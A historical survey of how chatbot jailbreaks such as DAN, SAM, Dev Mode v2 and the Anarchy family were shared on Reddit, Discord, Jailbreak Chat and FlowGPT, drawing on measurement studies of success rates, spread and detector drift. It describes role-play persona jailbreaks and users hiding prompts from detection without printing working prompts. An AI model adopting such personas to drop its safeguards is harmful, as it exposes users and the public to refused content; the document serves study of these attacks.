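# r/ChatGPTJailbreak and the other places where chatbot jailbreaks were shared

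## Jailbreak prompts on r/ChatGPT and the start of r/ChatGPTJailbreak, 2022 to 2023

r/ChatGPTJailbreak was a public forum on Reddit where people posted and discussed ways of getting ChatGPT and other chatbots to answer requests they would normally refuse. It opened within months of 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lasted until December 2025, when Reddit banned it. By then it had more than 229,000 users, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025). In the first winter, though, most of the activity was on r/ChatGPT, the large general forum for users of the chatbot. The best-known early jailbreak, a role-play persona with the name DAN, came from there.

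### Prompts, safeguards and venues

A prompt is the text a user gives a chatbot. Safeguards are the training and filters that make the chatbot refuse some prompts. During training, people rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. The filters are separate programs that check the model's input and output and block text in forbidden categories. In the spring of 2023, for example, ChatGPT refused to tell a user how to pick a lock, on the ground that picking locks was illegal (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Bloomberg).

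A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Metz traces the word to the iPhone, whose owners got around its restrictions to add their own apps. The comparison is imperfect because, as *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out, writing a chatbot jailbreak takes no extensive knowledge of the model. That paper was the first measurement study of the jailbreaks that people shared online. Chatbot jailbreaks suit a forum well because they are mostly ordinary prose, and anyone can copy one, change a few words and post the result.

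Shen and colleagues found no strict definition of a jailbreak prompt and largely relied on the tags that users put on their posts. As a check, three people sorted 200 prompts from the jailbreak group and 200 from the rest, and they agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 means complete agreement). So people seem to recognize jailbreaks consistently enough to count them.

Most of the sharing took place on subreddits, Discord servers and prompt marketplaces, which differ in who controls them. A subreddit is a Reddit forum on a particular topic. Anyone can read a public one, account holders can post and reply, and posters can add a tag, or "flair", to show what kind of post it is. Volunteer moderators set the subreddit's rules and remove what breaks them. They must also follow Reddit's site-wide rules, and Reddit's staff can remove material or close a whole subreddit. Reddit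 reported that in the first half of 2024, moderators removed 1.6% of everything users created and staff removed 1.5%.

A Discord server is a group of chat channels that people join through an invitation link. Shen and colleagues call Discord a private platform for that reason, but some servers' links are online for anyone to use. *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* (2025), a study of moderation on Discord, distinguishes these servers from ones that restrict their invitations. Shen and colleagues found all six servers in their first sample through Disboard, a public directory. Members can post, and a server's moderators can mute or ban them or delete their messages.

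Prompt marketplaces such as FlowGPT are websites where users publish, find and rate prompts, often for free. Visitors search by tag instead of reading through a thread, and the site's operators decide which prompts stay up.

### DAN and r/ChatGPT

In December 2022 r/ChatGPT was full of posts in which users made "evil" versions of the chatbot. A 22-year-old electrical engineering student who posted as u/walkerspider, and gave reporters only the name Walker, was reading them. He told Insider (Getahun, *Breaking ChatGPT*, 2023) that he wanted a neutral version that dropped the restrictions without asking for anything nasty, because the restrictions also seemed to block harmless material. After about an hour and a half of testing he had DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character for ChatGPT to play. His post, "DAN is my new friend", rose to the top of the forum, according to The Washington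 Post (*Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN*, 2023). Few people outside the forum noticed at the time.

Within days some users found that DAN had stopped working. Others reworded it until it worked again and posted the results as numbered versions. According to *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, the first guide to DAN was posted on 15 December 2022, DAN 2.0 on 16 December, DAN 3.0 on 9 January 2023 and DAN 5.0 on 4 February. David Blunk, who came up with DAN 3.0, told Getahun that there was a "fun side" to getting the chatbot to break its rules. The maker of DAN 5.0, u/SessionGloomy, told Getahun that he had wanted to see whether he could get past the filters and how popular his post would be compared with those of other DAN makers.

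A tweet about DAN 5.0 on 5 February drew almost 7,300 likes in a day, and Insider's interviews ran a week later. Futurism reported that users on r/ChatGPT had meanwhile moved on to DAN 6.0, DAN 7.0 and a shorter, related prompt called SAM.

Sources disagree about who posted the prompt first. Know Your Meme credits u/Seabout, in a post of 15 December, while The Washington Post, Getahun and the games site Kotaku credit walkerspider. The text that Know Your Meme prints under Seabout's name opens with the same sentences as the text The Washington Post prints under walkerspider's, so the two appear to be the same prompt. Know Your Meme describes Seabout's post as an instructional guide, so Seabout probably wrote up a prompt that walkerspider had already shared on the forum. In that case, walkerspider's post dates from 15 December or shortly before, but no report gives the exact day.

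At least two versions of DAN had appeared on r/ChatGPT before Christmas 2022, earlier than any in the best dataset. The earliest DAN-family prompt in that dataset, Shen and colleagues' sample, dates from 8 January 2023 and comes from another subreddit, r/ChatGPTPromptGenius. Variants reached other subreddits and Discord from 9 February.

The explanation is almost certainly the sampling. The earliest prompt in the first release of the dataset dates from 27 December 2022, nearly two weeks after the first guide to DAN. On r/ChatGPT, Shen and colleagues considered only posts with the flair "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas", and they extracted only prompts in a standard layout. The dataset would therefore have missed an untagged post from mid-December, or one that consisted of screenshots. DAN entered the dataset on 8 January, but that date is not evidence of where it began. Claims based on these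 data about which subreddit had a given jailbreak first need the same caution.

In February 2023, a columnist for the internet culture newsletter Garbage Day gave an impression of r/ChatGPT as "one big crowdsourced project" for making ChatGPT do what it shouldn't, in an issue titled *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT Into Breaking Its Own Content*. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) reports a scrape of 56,409 posts from r/ChatGPT in March 2023 and a search for five terms connected with jailbreaks, in which DAN dominated the results. The search shows which terms people used, but not what share of the posts passed on a working prompt.

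The press mostly relied on users' posts to judge whether DAN worked. Reporters for Motherboard, Vice's technology section, tried it themselves. ChatGPT took on the persona but still refused when they asked for the worst word it knew and for a government secret.

Shen and colleagues later ran a much larger test with 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the eleven largest families in their data. They asked a March 2023 version of ChatGPT 390 questions from categories that OpenAI's usage policy disallowed, repeating each question five times with each jailbreak. The model answered 68.5% of the time with a jailbreak and 41.0% of the time without one. The rate without a jailbreak was that high because the questions included topics such as legal advice and political lobbying, on which the safeguards were already weak. Fifteen of the 55 jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The jailbreaks did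 raise the average, but by less than screenshots would have suggested, and the test covered only families that had already proved popular enough to spread.

Garbage Day described a growing suspicion among r/ChatGPT users that OpenAI's staff were watching the forum and patching jailbreaks as they rose to the top. By 6 February, posters were asking whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to stop responding to the word DAN. OpenAI declined to comment when The Washington Post asked about DAN. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the paper in December that the company was updating the model every week.

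The timing fits the suspicion, but OpenAI didn't need to read Reddit to find jailbreaks, because everyone who tried one typed it into the company's own product. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, similarly told Getahun that users were helping the company build its guardrails through their queries. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company learned from how people used its technology and would warn, suspend or even ban users who kept breaking its policies. None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI worked from the subreddit.

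### The founding of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

The beginnings of the smaller forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, are poorly documented. The reporters who interviewed DAN's makers wrote about r/ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues describe r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a subreddit for sharing jailbreaks, but don't say who founded it, when it opened or what its rules were.

The figures from Shen and colleagues fit a founding date for r/ChatGPTJailbreak between December 2022 and the first months of 2023, and I would not date it more precisely than that. The forum had 456 posts by 30 April 2023. Shen and colleagues write that it attracted 12,800 members "in just six months", and elsewhere in the same paper they give 13,500, presumably from a slightly later count. ChatGPT was only five months old at the end of April, so either they counted members after that or the six months are a round number.

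Reddit's site-wide rules applied to the forum from the start. Reddit's 2025 notice cited one of them, Rule 8, which according to PiunikaWeb usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. The founders' own rules, if any, are unknown. Users commonly posted jailbreaks in a standard layout, such as a table, as they also did on r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTPromptGenius.

No evidence has turned up that the moderators of r/ChatGPT were pushing jailbreaks out, which would be the obvious reason for wanting a separate forum. The available evidence suggests the opposite, since r/ChatGPT had a post flair for jailbreaks and posts about DAN rose to the top of it. Users often complained about censorship, but they blamed OpenAI. SessionGloomy told Inverse's Pero, in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, that jailbreaking was a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship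 by OpenAI". Blunk agreed that the company should take responsibility for its model but also thought it had become too restrictive. Neither of them is on record as blaming the forum's moderators.

Fear of OpenAI's attention is another possible motive, though a public forum with "jailbreak" in its name would have been easy to find. Crowding on r/ChatGPT seems more likely. That subreddit covered everything to do with the chatbot, and a new jailbreak had to compete with popular posts on other subjects. Sherwood News reported in *Subpar* that the subreddit's busiest day for comments in the spring of 2023, with 5,800, followed a post by a worker who had lost a job to AI. Still, this explanation is a guess from circumstances, and some jailbreakers wanted a large audience. SessionGloomy needed one because, as he told Pero, he partly wanted to "join the leagues" of DAN creators.

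### The two forums in 2023

Most of the audience was on r/ChatGPT, which had 2.3 million users according to Shen and colleagues, about 170 times as many as r/ChatGPTJailbreak's 13,500. r/ChatGPTPromptGenius had 97,500. r/ChatGPTJailbreak already ranked among the top 5% of subreddits by size, mainly because most subreddits are very small.

Posts followed membership closely. Up to 30 April 2023 Shen and colleagues collected 79,436 posts from r/ChatGPT and 456 from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, or roughly 34 posts per thousand members on each. On this rough measure the specialists were no more talkative than the general public. (Joining a subreddit takes one click, and plenty of people read without joining, so the member counts are a loose guide to the readership of either.)

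Shen and colleagues extracted a jailbreak from about one in six posts on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, compared with about one in 700 on r/ChatGPT. These figures overstate the difference somewhat, because they treated every post on r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a candidate but only the tagged posts on r/ChatGPT. Even so, a newcomer who wanted only jailbreaks would have found them much faster on r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Readers on r/ChatGPT could filter posts by flair, and more people there tried out each new version.

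Amateurs wrote most of the jailbreaks, with no guarantee that they worked. Shen and colleagues found that forum users often discussed in the comments whether a jailbreak worked.

Neither Shen and colleagues' description nor the press interviews identify a moderator who served on both forums or a standing link from one to the other. Jailbreakers remained on the larger forum, r/ChatGPT, after the smaller one opened. Some months after DAN 5.0, Pero was still finding them there, including Shashank Pandey, a 16-year-old in India who wrote his own jailbreaks and called it "just fun".

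Votes on Reddit push up the posts people like, and a popular jailbreak could keep its votes long after it stopped working. In early 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student who had been collecting jailbreaks from Reddit and other forums, opened Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors voted on how well each jailbreak worked.

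## Alex Albert's Jailbreak Chat and the move to Anthropic, 2023

Albert began testing language models in the summer of 2022, when he and his friends tried to get GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to say funny things. When ChatGPT came out, he used it for homework and other things, and then came across "these jailbreaking subreddits". He told this story to Nathan Labenz in April 2023 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in an episode titled *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*.

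For a while he was writing new jailbreaks nearly every day and posting some of them on Reddit. He liked DAN, but he found the way jailbreaks were shared "such a disorganized process". People posted prompts at random, and finding a particular one could mean hunting for a post from two months earlier. So he scraped all the jailbreaks he could find, added his own and put them on one website. He had meant to give each chatbot its own section, including Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, but dropped the idea when he found that the same prompts worked on all of them with small changes.

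Albert didn't name the subreddits. r/ChatGPTJailbreak and r/ChatGPT are the obvious candidates, but nobody has published a count of how many prompts came from either. He described no arrangement with the moderators, and as far as his account goes, he copied public posts.

Jailbreak Chat was online by 20 February 2023. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of how jailbreaks changed during 2023, cites a copy of the site archived on that date.

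### How the site worked

Anyone could upload a prompt, and it went onto the site after what Piet and colleagues call a brief vetting process, though they don't say what that involved. In April 2023, Albert said he would add one of his own prompts only if it had produced answers to the worst requests he could think of.

Logged-in visitors could vote a prompt up if it worked and down if it didn't, and could change their vote later. The site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. On 9 June 2023 the top prompt was Dev Mode v2. Most prompts were general-purpose, with a marked gap for the user's own question. Visitors could quickly copy a prompt's text or send someone a link to it.

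Albert also gave prompts a "jailbreak score". He wrote about 50 test questions, ranging from asking for a swear word to some very dangerous requests, and put them all to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, with each jailbreak in turn. GPT-3.5 then marked each of its own answers true or false for whether it contained anything offensive, and the score was the tally. Some jailbreaks got an offensive answer to nearly every question, while others got little more than a bad joke. The score was a rough guide at best, because an answer can be offensive without being useful to a criminal, and Albert had not yet run the test on GPT-4, the newer model, which he considered the hardest to jailbreak.

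Jailbreak Chat's main advantage over a forum thread was that its votes were supposed to show whether a prompt worked. People on Reddit could vote for a jailbreak because it was funny or because they liked the screenshots. Jailbreak Chat also let people link to a prompt, so everyone saw the same version, while people on the subreddits pasted huge blocks of text. Albert had set out to keep the prompts tidy, but he came to think it mattered more that people could see which ones were working and build on them.

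The list was also short enough to read in an afternoon. Shen and colleagues took 79 jailbreaks from it, all dated between February and May 2023, compared with 225 from r/ChatGPTJailbreak up to that November.

Voting didn't entirely solve the problem of stale prompts. Users who had upvoted a prompt could change their vote when it stopped working, but they didn't have to, and a total built up over months takes a long time to fall. Each prompt also had only one net total, which couldn't show whether it worked better on one model than another. In April 2023, Metz reported that one of the site's prompts, which worked on ChatGPT's original model, seemed to work only occasionally on GPT-4.

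### Rebuilding the site's history from its votes

Jailbreak Chat is no longer maintained, but the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saved many copies of the site. Piet and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 188 snapshots dated from 26 February to 27 December 2023. Each showed every prompt's upvotes and downvotes at the time. They dropped prompts that needed several turns of conversation or had no place to insert the user's question, which left 76.

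Piet and colleagues wanted the votes to test jailbreak detectors, programs that flag a jailbreak before the chatbot answers it. A detector trained on one month's jailbreaks may miss later ones. To measure this, they needed a realistic day-by-day stream of jailbreaks. AI companies have such streams in their logs but keep them private, so the researchers made an artificial one.

There were several snapshots on some days and none on others, so Piet and colleagues filled the gaps by drawing a straight line between neighbouring vote counts, then averaged the counts for each day. They treated each prompt as having appeared on the day it had the most net votes, as a stand-in for when it went viral, and ignored its votes before then.

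They then imagined two kinds of user. Novices want any jailbreak that works and tend to find the well-known ones, so they pick at random in proportion to net votes. Experienced users follow what is trending, so they pick in proportion to how fast each prompt is gaining votes. Prompts with negative totals have no chance with novices, and prompts that are losing votes have none with experienced users. For each day the program made ten picks, and each pick had an even chance of coming from either kind of user. A prompt's expected share of the day's picks is therefore

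½ × (its net votes ÷ all net votes) + ½ × (its gain ÷ all gains),

with negative numbers counted as zero.

Suppose the site lists only three prompts. A is an old favourite that has stopped gaining votes, B is still gaining them slowly, and C is new.

| Prompt | Net votes | Gain that day | Novices' picks | Experienced users' picks | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
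| B | 30 | 2 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 10 | 8 | 10% | 80% | 45% |

C ranks first with a sixth of A's votes. But that depends on an even split between the two kinds of user, which Piet and colleagues assumed rather than estimated from data. If four users in five were novices, the shares would be 48%, 28% and 24%, and C would rank last.

Picking ten prompts a day over about ten months gave 3,000 simulated jailbreak attempts, and different prompts dominated at different times. Piet and colleagues added about 900 jailbreaks from JailbreakHub, Shen and colleagues' dataset, and added harmful questions to those that had none. A detector trained on the first month of the combined data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

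The votes on Jailbreak Chat show that voters' favourite prompts changed over the year. The detector result is less direct evidence of this change, since roughly three quarters of the jailbreaks in that test came from the simulation and the speed of change partly reflects its assumptions. None of this measures how often anyone used a prompt from the site. The snapshots recorded votes but not visits, copies or conversations with a chatbot, and plenty of people presumably copied a prompt without logging in to vote. The simulation also can't show whether jailbreaking was growing or shrinking, because it fixes the number of attempts at ten per day.

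### Albert's case for jailbreaking in public

By March 2023 Albert could reach many more people on Twitter than he was likely to reach with a forum post. On 16 March, in the week OpenAI released GPT-4, he tweeted what he called the first jailbreak to get around the model's filters every time. He had generalized an idea from Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student. The tweet had more than 1.4 million views within a week, and some people replied to ask why he was doing this.

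In *Report #5* (2023), an issue of his newsletter The Prompt Report, Albert gave three reasons for sharing jailbreaks. He thought a thousand people writing them would find many more kinds of attack than ten researchers in a lab, and that it was better to find these attacks now than in five years, when models would be more powerful. He also wanted to expose the choices OpenAI made when it trained its models to refuse, which he believed made them duller and less capable. Finally, he wanted people outside the AI world to join the conversation. In the interview he called jailbreaks "the clickbait of the AI world", and meant it as a point in their favour.

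Albert told The Cognitive Revolution that he was fine with a chatbot blocking requests that came close to things society had agreed to make illegal, such as killing people or making drugs. He wanted users to have more control in grey areas.

Security researchers often tell the maker of a system about a flaw before making it public, a practice called responsible disclosure. Albert didn't do this with his jailbreaks. He wrote that OpenAI already knew about many of the weaknesses, and that Kumar had tried to contact the company about theirs weeks before the tweet. But Albert said people should always report a flaw to OpenAI confidentially if it might expose users' private information. He published his jailbreak prompts but withheld the worst answers he had obtained.

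He defended this openness mainly by arguing that it could do little harm with the models of early 2023. A determined person could find much of the same information online, and the answers Albert got from a jailbroken GPT-4 tended to be short on detail. He expected to need more discretion as models improved, and said GPT-5 might be "a whole different ballgame".

His experience with Claude, described in the same interview, counts against that judgement. When he tried one of his GPT-4 jailbreaks on it, the answers were specific enough to shock him a little. By his own account, the prompts on his site worked on other companies' chatbots with small changes, so it wasn't enough for GPT-4's answers to be shallow.

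Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared Albert's tweet about the GPT-4 jailbreak with approval and wrote that the company was considering a bounty program or a network of red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. In April OpenAI announced a bug bounty that paid people for reporting security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. Albert saw the announcement on the morning of the interview and wondered aloud whether the company's talk about safety was "all just lip service in a way".

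Two days later, Albert went through the possible reasons in *Report 8* (2023) and partly accepted each one. OpenAI was getting the work for free, but he had benefited from it too. The company didn't think jailbreaks were a serious problem, and he agreed that they were minor for the moment, though a sign of worse to come. The third reason was that there were too many variations to pay for them all. But OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. Albert argued that the company must have tested a finite set of requests to get a figure like that, so it could pay the people whose jailbreaks ended up in the next set.

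That argument is weaker than it looks, because the 82% figure concerned requests for prohibited content, and a company can list those without having a list of jailbreaks. His better point was that the same few tactics kept recurring, so OpenAI could have paid for new tactics and ignored rewordings of old ones.

The obvious objection to Jailbreak Chat is that a ranked list is just as convenient for people who mean harm. Piet and colleagues' novice, who wants a jailbreak that works and doesn't care how, could be a bored student or a scammer. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that what she saw was mostly playful but that people could use the same methods in less playful ways. Metz also reported that a visitor to the site had recently sent Albert a prompt that could get GPT-4 to explain in detail how to make a Molotov cocktail.

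Albert would presumably reply that the list helped the defenders more. He told Labenz, "I know for a fact that OpenAI looks at my site", and said the company used ideas from it in training. He didn't say how he knew, although he had talked to some OpenAI employees. If he was right, the list's value to defenders depended largely on how quickly the company acted, because the top of the list was available to everyone in the meantime. He thought OpenAI had been updating GPT-3.5 about every two weeks, without fixing everything each time, and GPT-4 had gone four weeks with no update.

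The site most clearly benefited outside researchers, who couldn't see OpenAI's logs. Shen and colleagues included its prompts in their dataset, and Piet and colleagues could not have built their simulation without its votes. There is no comparable record of harm, but nobody seems to have looked for one, and someone who used a prompt from the site to commit a crime would have had no reason to mention it.

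### The end of the site and the job at Anthropic

Albert published the site's code in April 2023, according to his newsletter archive, and sent his last regular report on 11 May. New jailbreaks stopped appearing on the site at about the same time. Shen and colleagues write that the site "ceased updating after May 2023", but Piet and colleagues write that it was maintained from early 2023 to 2024.

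The two dates probably describe different things. Shen and colleagues collected prompts, the newest of which was from May. Piet and colleagues collected votes and had snapshots of a working site until 27 December. They drew picks for their experienced users until late December, and those users can only pick a prompt that is gaining votes, so visitors were probably still voting then. Most likely, Jailbreak Chat stopped adding prompts after May 2023, stayed online with voting open for the rest of the year, and closed or stopped working properly sometime in 2024.

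On 30 June, Albert announced in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* (2023) that he had graduated, moved house twice and started at Anthropic as a resident prompt engineer. New prompts had stopped appearing some weeks earlier, so a rule imposed by his employer probably wasn't the reason. Albert hasn't given one, but finishing a degree and changing careers would be enough to explain it.

About a year later he returned to the podcast, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Interpreter*, and remembered his first title as "prompt engineer and librarian". He had helped large customers with their prompts, worked on fine-tuning and evaluating models, and taken part in the launch of Claude 3. About a month before that interview he had moved to developer relations, where he was building and leading the team that works with outside programmers. AI Engineer's *Alex Albert*, a profile by the conference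 organizer, lists him as leading "Claude Relations". That title is out of date, since by May 2026 he was a research product manager working on what the next Claude model should be good at, according to Behind the Craft's *Inside How Anthropic Is Building the Next Claude* (2026).

Jailbreak Chat indirectly helped Albert get the job at Anthropic. Labenz invited him onto the podcast as the site's creator and, when Albert described what his jailbreaks had done to Claude, offered to put him in touch with people at Anthropic. A year later Labenz half-jokingly claimed some credit for the job, and Albert thanked him. Albert said that after the episode he had got in touch with people at several AI labs and then gone through Anthropic's hiring process.

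That account comes from two people on friendly terms, one of whom was seeking the compliment, and Anthropic hasn't published its reasons for hiring him. He also had a newsletter with several thousand followers, a jailbreak that had spread on Twitter and a computer science degree. The site made him visible to people who could introduce him, but there isn't enough evidence to say more. He told Labenz that part of his job at Anthropic was to try to jailbreak each new model.

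## How jailbreaks moved between Reddit, Discord and FlowGPT, 2023 to 2025

When Jailbreak Chat stopped adding prompts in May 2023, people were still posting jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord, and increasingly on the prompt marketplace FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues' JailbreakHub dataset is the best evidence of how jailbreaks passed between these places. They collected 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

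### What the dataset counts

The prompts came from 14 sources: three subreddits, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing collections. One of the websites, AIPRM, offers a browser extension that adds ready-made prompts to ChatGPT and had about a million users.

| Source | Posts collected | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPTJailbreak | 1,602 | 225 | 140 |
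| r/ChatGPT | 163,549 | 176 | 1 |
| r/ChatGPTPromptGenius | 3,536 | 24 | 7 |
| Six Discord servers | 1,246 | 469 | 376 |
| FlowGPT | – | 405 | – |
| Jailbreak Chat | – | 79 | – |
| AIPRM | – | 25 | – |
| Two existing collections | – | 2 | – |

The selection rules explain part of the gap in jailbreak rates between r/ChatGPTJailbreak and r/ChatGPT, because r/ChatGPT's total of 163,549 posts includes untagged ones, but jailbreaks were taken only from tagged ones. Still, r/ChatGPT would have needed nearly 23,000 jailbreaks to match the smaller forum's rate, and it is hard to believe that so many went untagged.

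Discord's rate is higher still because the researchers collected only from channels set aside for prompts. They searched the Disboard directory for "ChatGPT" and, from the 20 largest servers in the results, kept the six that had such channels. One server, called ChatGPT, supplied 214 of the 469 jailbreaks. Another, Spreadsheet Warriors, supplied 61, all from three accounts. This method excluded servers that didn't advertise on Disboard.

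On the websites, Shen and colleagues relied mostly on uploaders' own labels to identify jailbreaks. They took every FlowGPT prompt tagged "jailbreak" and every AIPRM prompt with that word in its title, description or text. AIPRM's low count, 25 out of 3,930 prompts, could therefore mean that its users rarely shared jailbreaks or that they called them something else.

### From Discord and Reddit to the websites

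To follow jailbreaks from place to place, Shen and colleagues sorted them into families by measuring the Levenshtein distance between every pair. This is the number of characters one has to add, delete or replace to turn one text into another. ("Cat" is one step from "cart" and three from "dog".) They converted the distances into similarity scores, linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5, and used an algorithm to find clusters of prompts with many links to each other and few to the rest.

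This produced 131 families, about nine in ten of which had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families reached two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones reached seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copied and varied the jailbreaks that worked, while the rest soon disappeared. That is plausible, but a family with more prompts also has more chances to appear in another place or at a later date, which explains some of the difference.

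Families generally appeared on Reddit or Discord first and on websites last, with an average delay of 23 days. This order would be consistent with website owners and their users collecting jailbreaks from the forums, as Albert did for Jailbreak Chat. But the dates show only when a family first entered the sample, which can be well after it began circulating, as the early history of DAN shows. The researchers also did not monitor Twitter, so a jailbreak that seems to have gone from Discord to Reddit could have spread through a tweet.

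One family, which Shen and colleagues named Anarchy, took far longer to spread. It appeared on Discord on 3 April 2023, reached websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142, which would be around 23 August. The last prompt in the family dates from 9 September. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments in which users explicitly asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

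The researchers cautiously conclude that the delay may have been intentional. The comments are good evidence that some users wanted to keep these prompts off Reddit, but not that their requests caused the whole delay. The data would have missed any earlier Reddit post without the right flair or layout. Someone did eventually post the prompts publicly.

The secretive users had some reason to worry. Shen and colleagues retested 55 popular jailbreaks on later versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The November version was more likely to answer a forbidden question without a jailbreak (41.6%) than with one. It also refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with a jailbreak that had stopped working, so it was apparently reacting to the jailbreak itself.

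The success rate of 129 sampled jailbreaks from smaller families fell from 64.4% in March to 16.2% in November. It started slightly below the rate for popular jailbreaks and ended slightly above it. Three of the 129, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time. These results are what one would expect if OpenAI had concentrated on the best-known prompts, but three jailbreaks are too few to show that keeping a jailbreak off Reddit helped it last.

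### Who shared them

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 (79%) did so only once. Another 28 accounts (3.5%) kept sharing them for more than 100 days. These accounts shared nine jailbreaks each on average and supplied roughly 18% of the total.

The most prolific account shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers between February and October 2023. Its owner joined discussions of strategy and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Discord users averaged about 2.6 jailbreaks per account, compared with 1.2 on r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

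Very few accounts seem to have shared jailbreaks on more than one platform. The counts for each source add up to 838 accounts, 35 more than the total of 803, so at most 35 accounts shared jailbreaks at two or more sources. Most of this overlap was between Discord servers. The six servers' counts add up to 210 accounts, but the average that Shen and colleagues give for Discord implies 183 different accounts. The difference makes up 27 of the 35, so no more than eight accounts shared jailbreaks on two subreddits or on two platforms.

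The number of people who posted on more than one platform was probably higher, because someone who used one name on Reddit and another on Discord would count as two accounts. Shen and colleagues deliberately didn't try to identify anyone. A jailbreak could also move without its author, because any reader of one forum could paste it into another. Still, the regulars in the data mostly went from one Discord server to another, and the figures don't support the idea that a single group of regulars posted the same jailbreaks everywhere.

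### FlowGPT and the shift to websites

FlowGPT, which described itself as "a community for anyone to share and discover the best prompts", opened in early 2023. Li (2024) dates the launch to 7 February, while SiliconANGLE's *AI app startup FlowGPT raises $10M in funding* (2024) puts it in January. The earliest FlowGPT prompt in JailbreakHub is from December 2022, before both dates, so the founders may have been testing the site or importing older prompts.

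Jailbreaks made up just under 5% of the 8,754 FlowGPT prompts in the dataset. Uploaders had to say which model a prompt was for, and about 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5. Fewer than 3% were for GPT-4, even though it had been out since March 2023.

Shen and colleagues found that the site became much more important in the autumn of 2023. Reddit and Discord together had supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks up to August, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. They describe users packaging a jailbreak with a model and releasing it on a website as a kind of service, while the forums did more of the promotion.

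"Websites" in those months can only mean FlowGPT, because the prompts from Jailbreak Chat end in May and those from AIPRM in June. The sample from other sources was also shrinking, as one of the six Discord servers has no prompts after April, two have none after September, and the Reddit collection stops on 30 November.

Jailbreaks kept appearing on r/ChatGPTJailbreak even as its share fell. The forum had 456 posts by the end of April and 1,602 by the end of November, and the proportion that yielded a jailbreak barely changed, from about one in six to one in seven.

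It is also unclear what FlowGPT's users were tagging. Piet and colleagues needed general-purpose jailbreaks for their detector tests. They began with 3,219 entries from JailbreakHub and had 2,674 after removing duplicates. They then used keywords to exclude 1,036 entries, all from FlowGPT, as role-play written for a single purpose, often a long story meant to produce explicit content. After checking the rest, mostly by hand, they kept a little over 900.

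These figures don't fit the ones in Shen and colleagues' paper, which has 1,405 jailbreaks, only 405 of them from FlowGPT. The 1,036 that Piet and colleagues removed is more than that FlowGPT total. They may have worked from a larger release, since Shen and colleagues had promised to update the dataset twice a year, but neither paper explains the difference. Subtracting one paper's figure from the other's would therefore be meaningless.

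In a month when websites supplied 75.5% of the jailbreaks and other sources 24.5%, though, excluding role-play would overturn the finding only if it made up more than about two thirds of the websites' jailbreaks, assuming the other sources contained none. The websites' remaining third would be roughly 25% of the original total, about the same as the other sources' share.

In Piet and colleagues' version, the excluded role-play made up 39% of the entries from all sources, so it must have made up more than 39% of FlowGPT's. If it made up exactly 39% of FlowGPT's entries in the month above, websites would still have supplied about 65% of what remained. The true share could well be over two thirds, since the later checks removed hundreds more entries, but Piet and colleagues don't break those removals down by source and month.

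Shen and colleagues' results also suggest that many of FlowGPT's jailbreaks had a narrow purpose. Two of the eleven largest jailbreak families they identified appeared only on FlowGPT. ChatGPT wrote a series of political campaign emails when they asked without a jailbreak, but when they asked using a prompt from one of these two families, it refused, saying that its sole purpose was "satisfying men's desires".

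Such a prompt can still be a jailbreak if it gets a chatbot to write a sex scene that it would otherwise refuse to write. Piet and colleagues call JailbreakHub's labels inaccurate, but they were looking for something narrower than Shen and colleagues were. The three people who checked a sample for Shen and colleagues agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they shared an idea of what a jailbreak was, not that the prompts worked for any request. In late 2023, FlowGPT was probably the largest source of prompts that users called jailbreaks, but it is unknown whether it was also the largest source of general-purpose ones.

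### FlowGPT after 2023

Shen and colleagues reported their findings to FlowGPT. In one passage they write that the site's security team was investigating, but in another they say that only LMSYS, the group behind the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged their disclosure. Perhaps they wrote the two passages at different times. They don't report any result.

In February 2024 FlowGPT announced $10 million in funding. Goodwater Capital led the round, and DCM, which had led an earlier one, also took part (FlowGPT press release, 2024). SiliconANGLE reported that users had created more than 100,000 "AI apps" on the site in 13 months, and cited a TechCrunch report that the company was struggling to moderate them. FlowGPT told TechCrunch that it was consulting experts in AI ethics.

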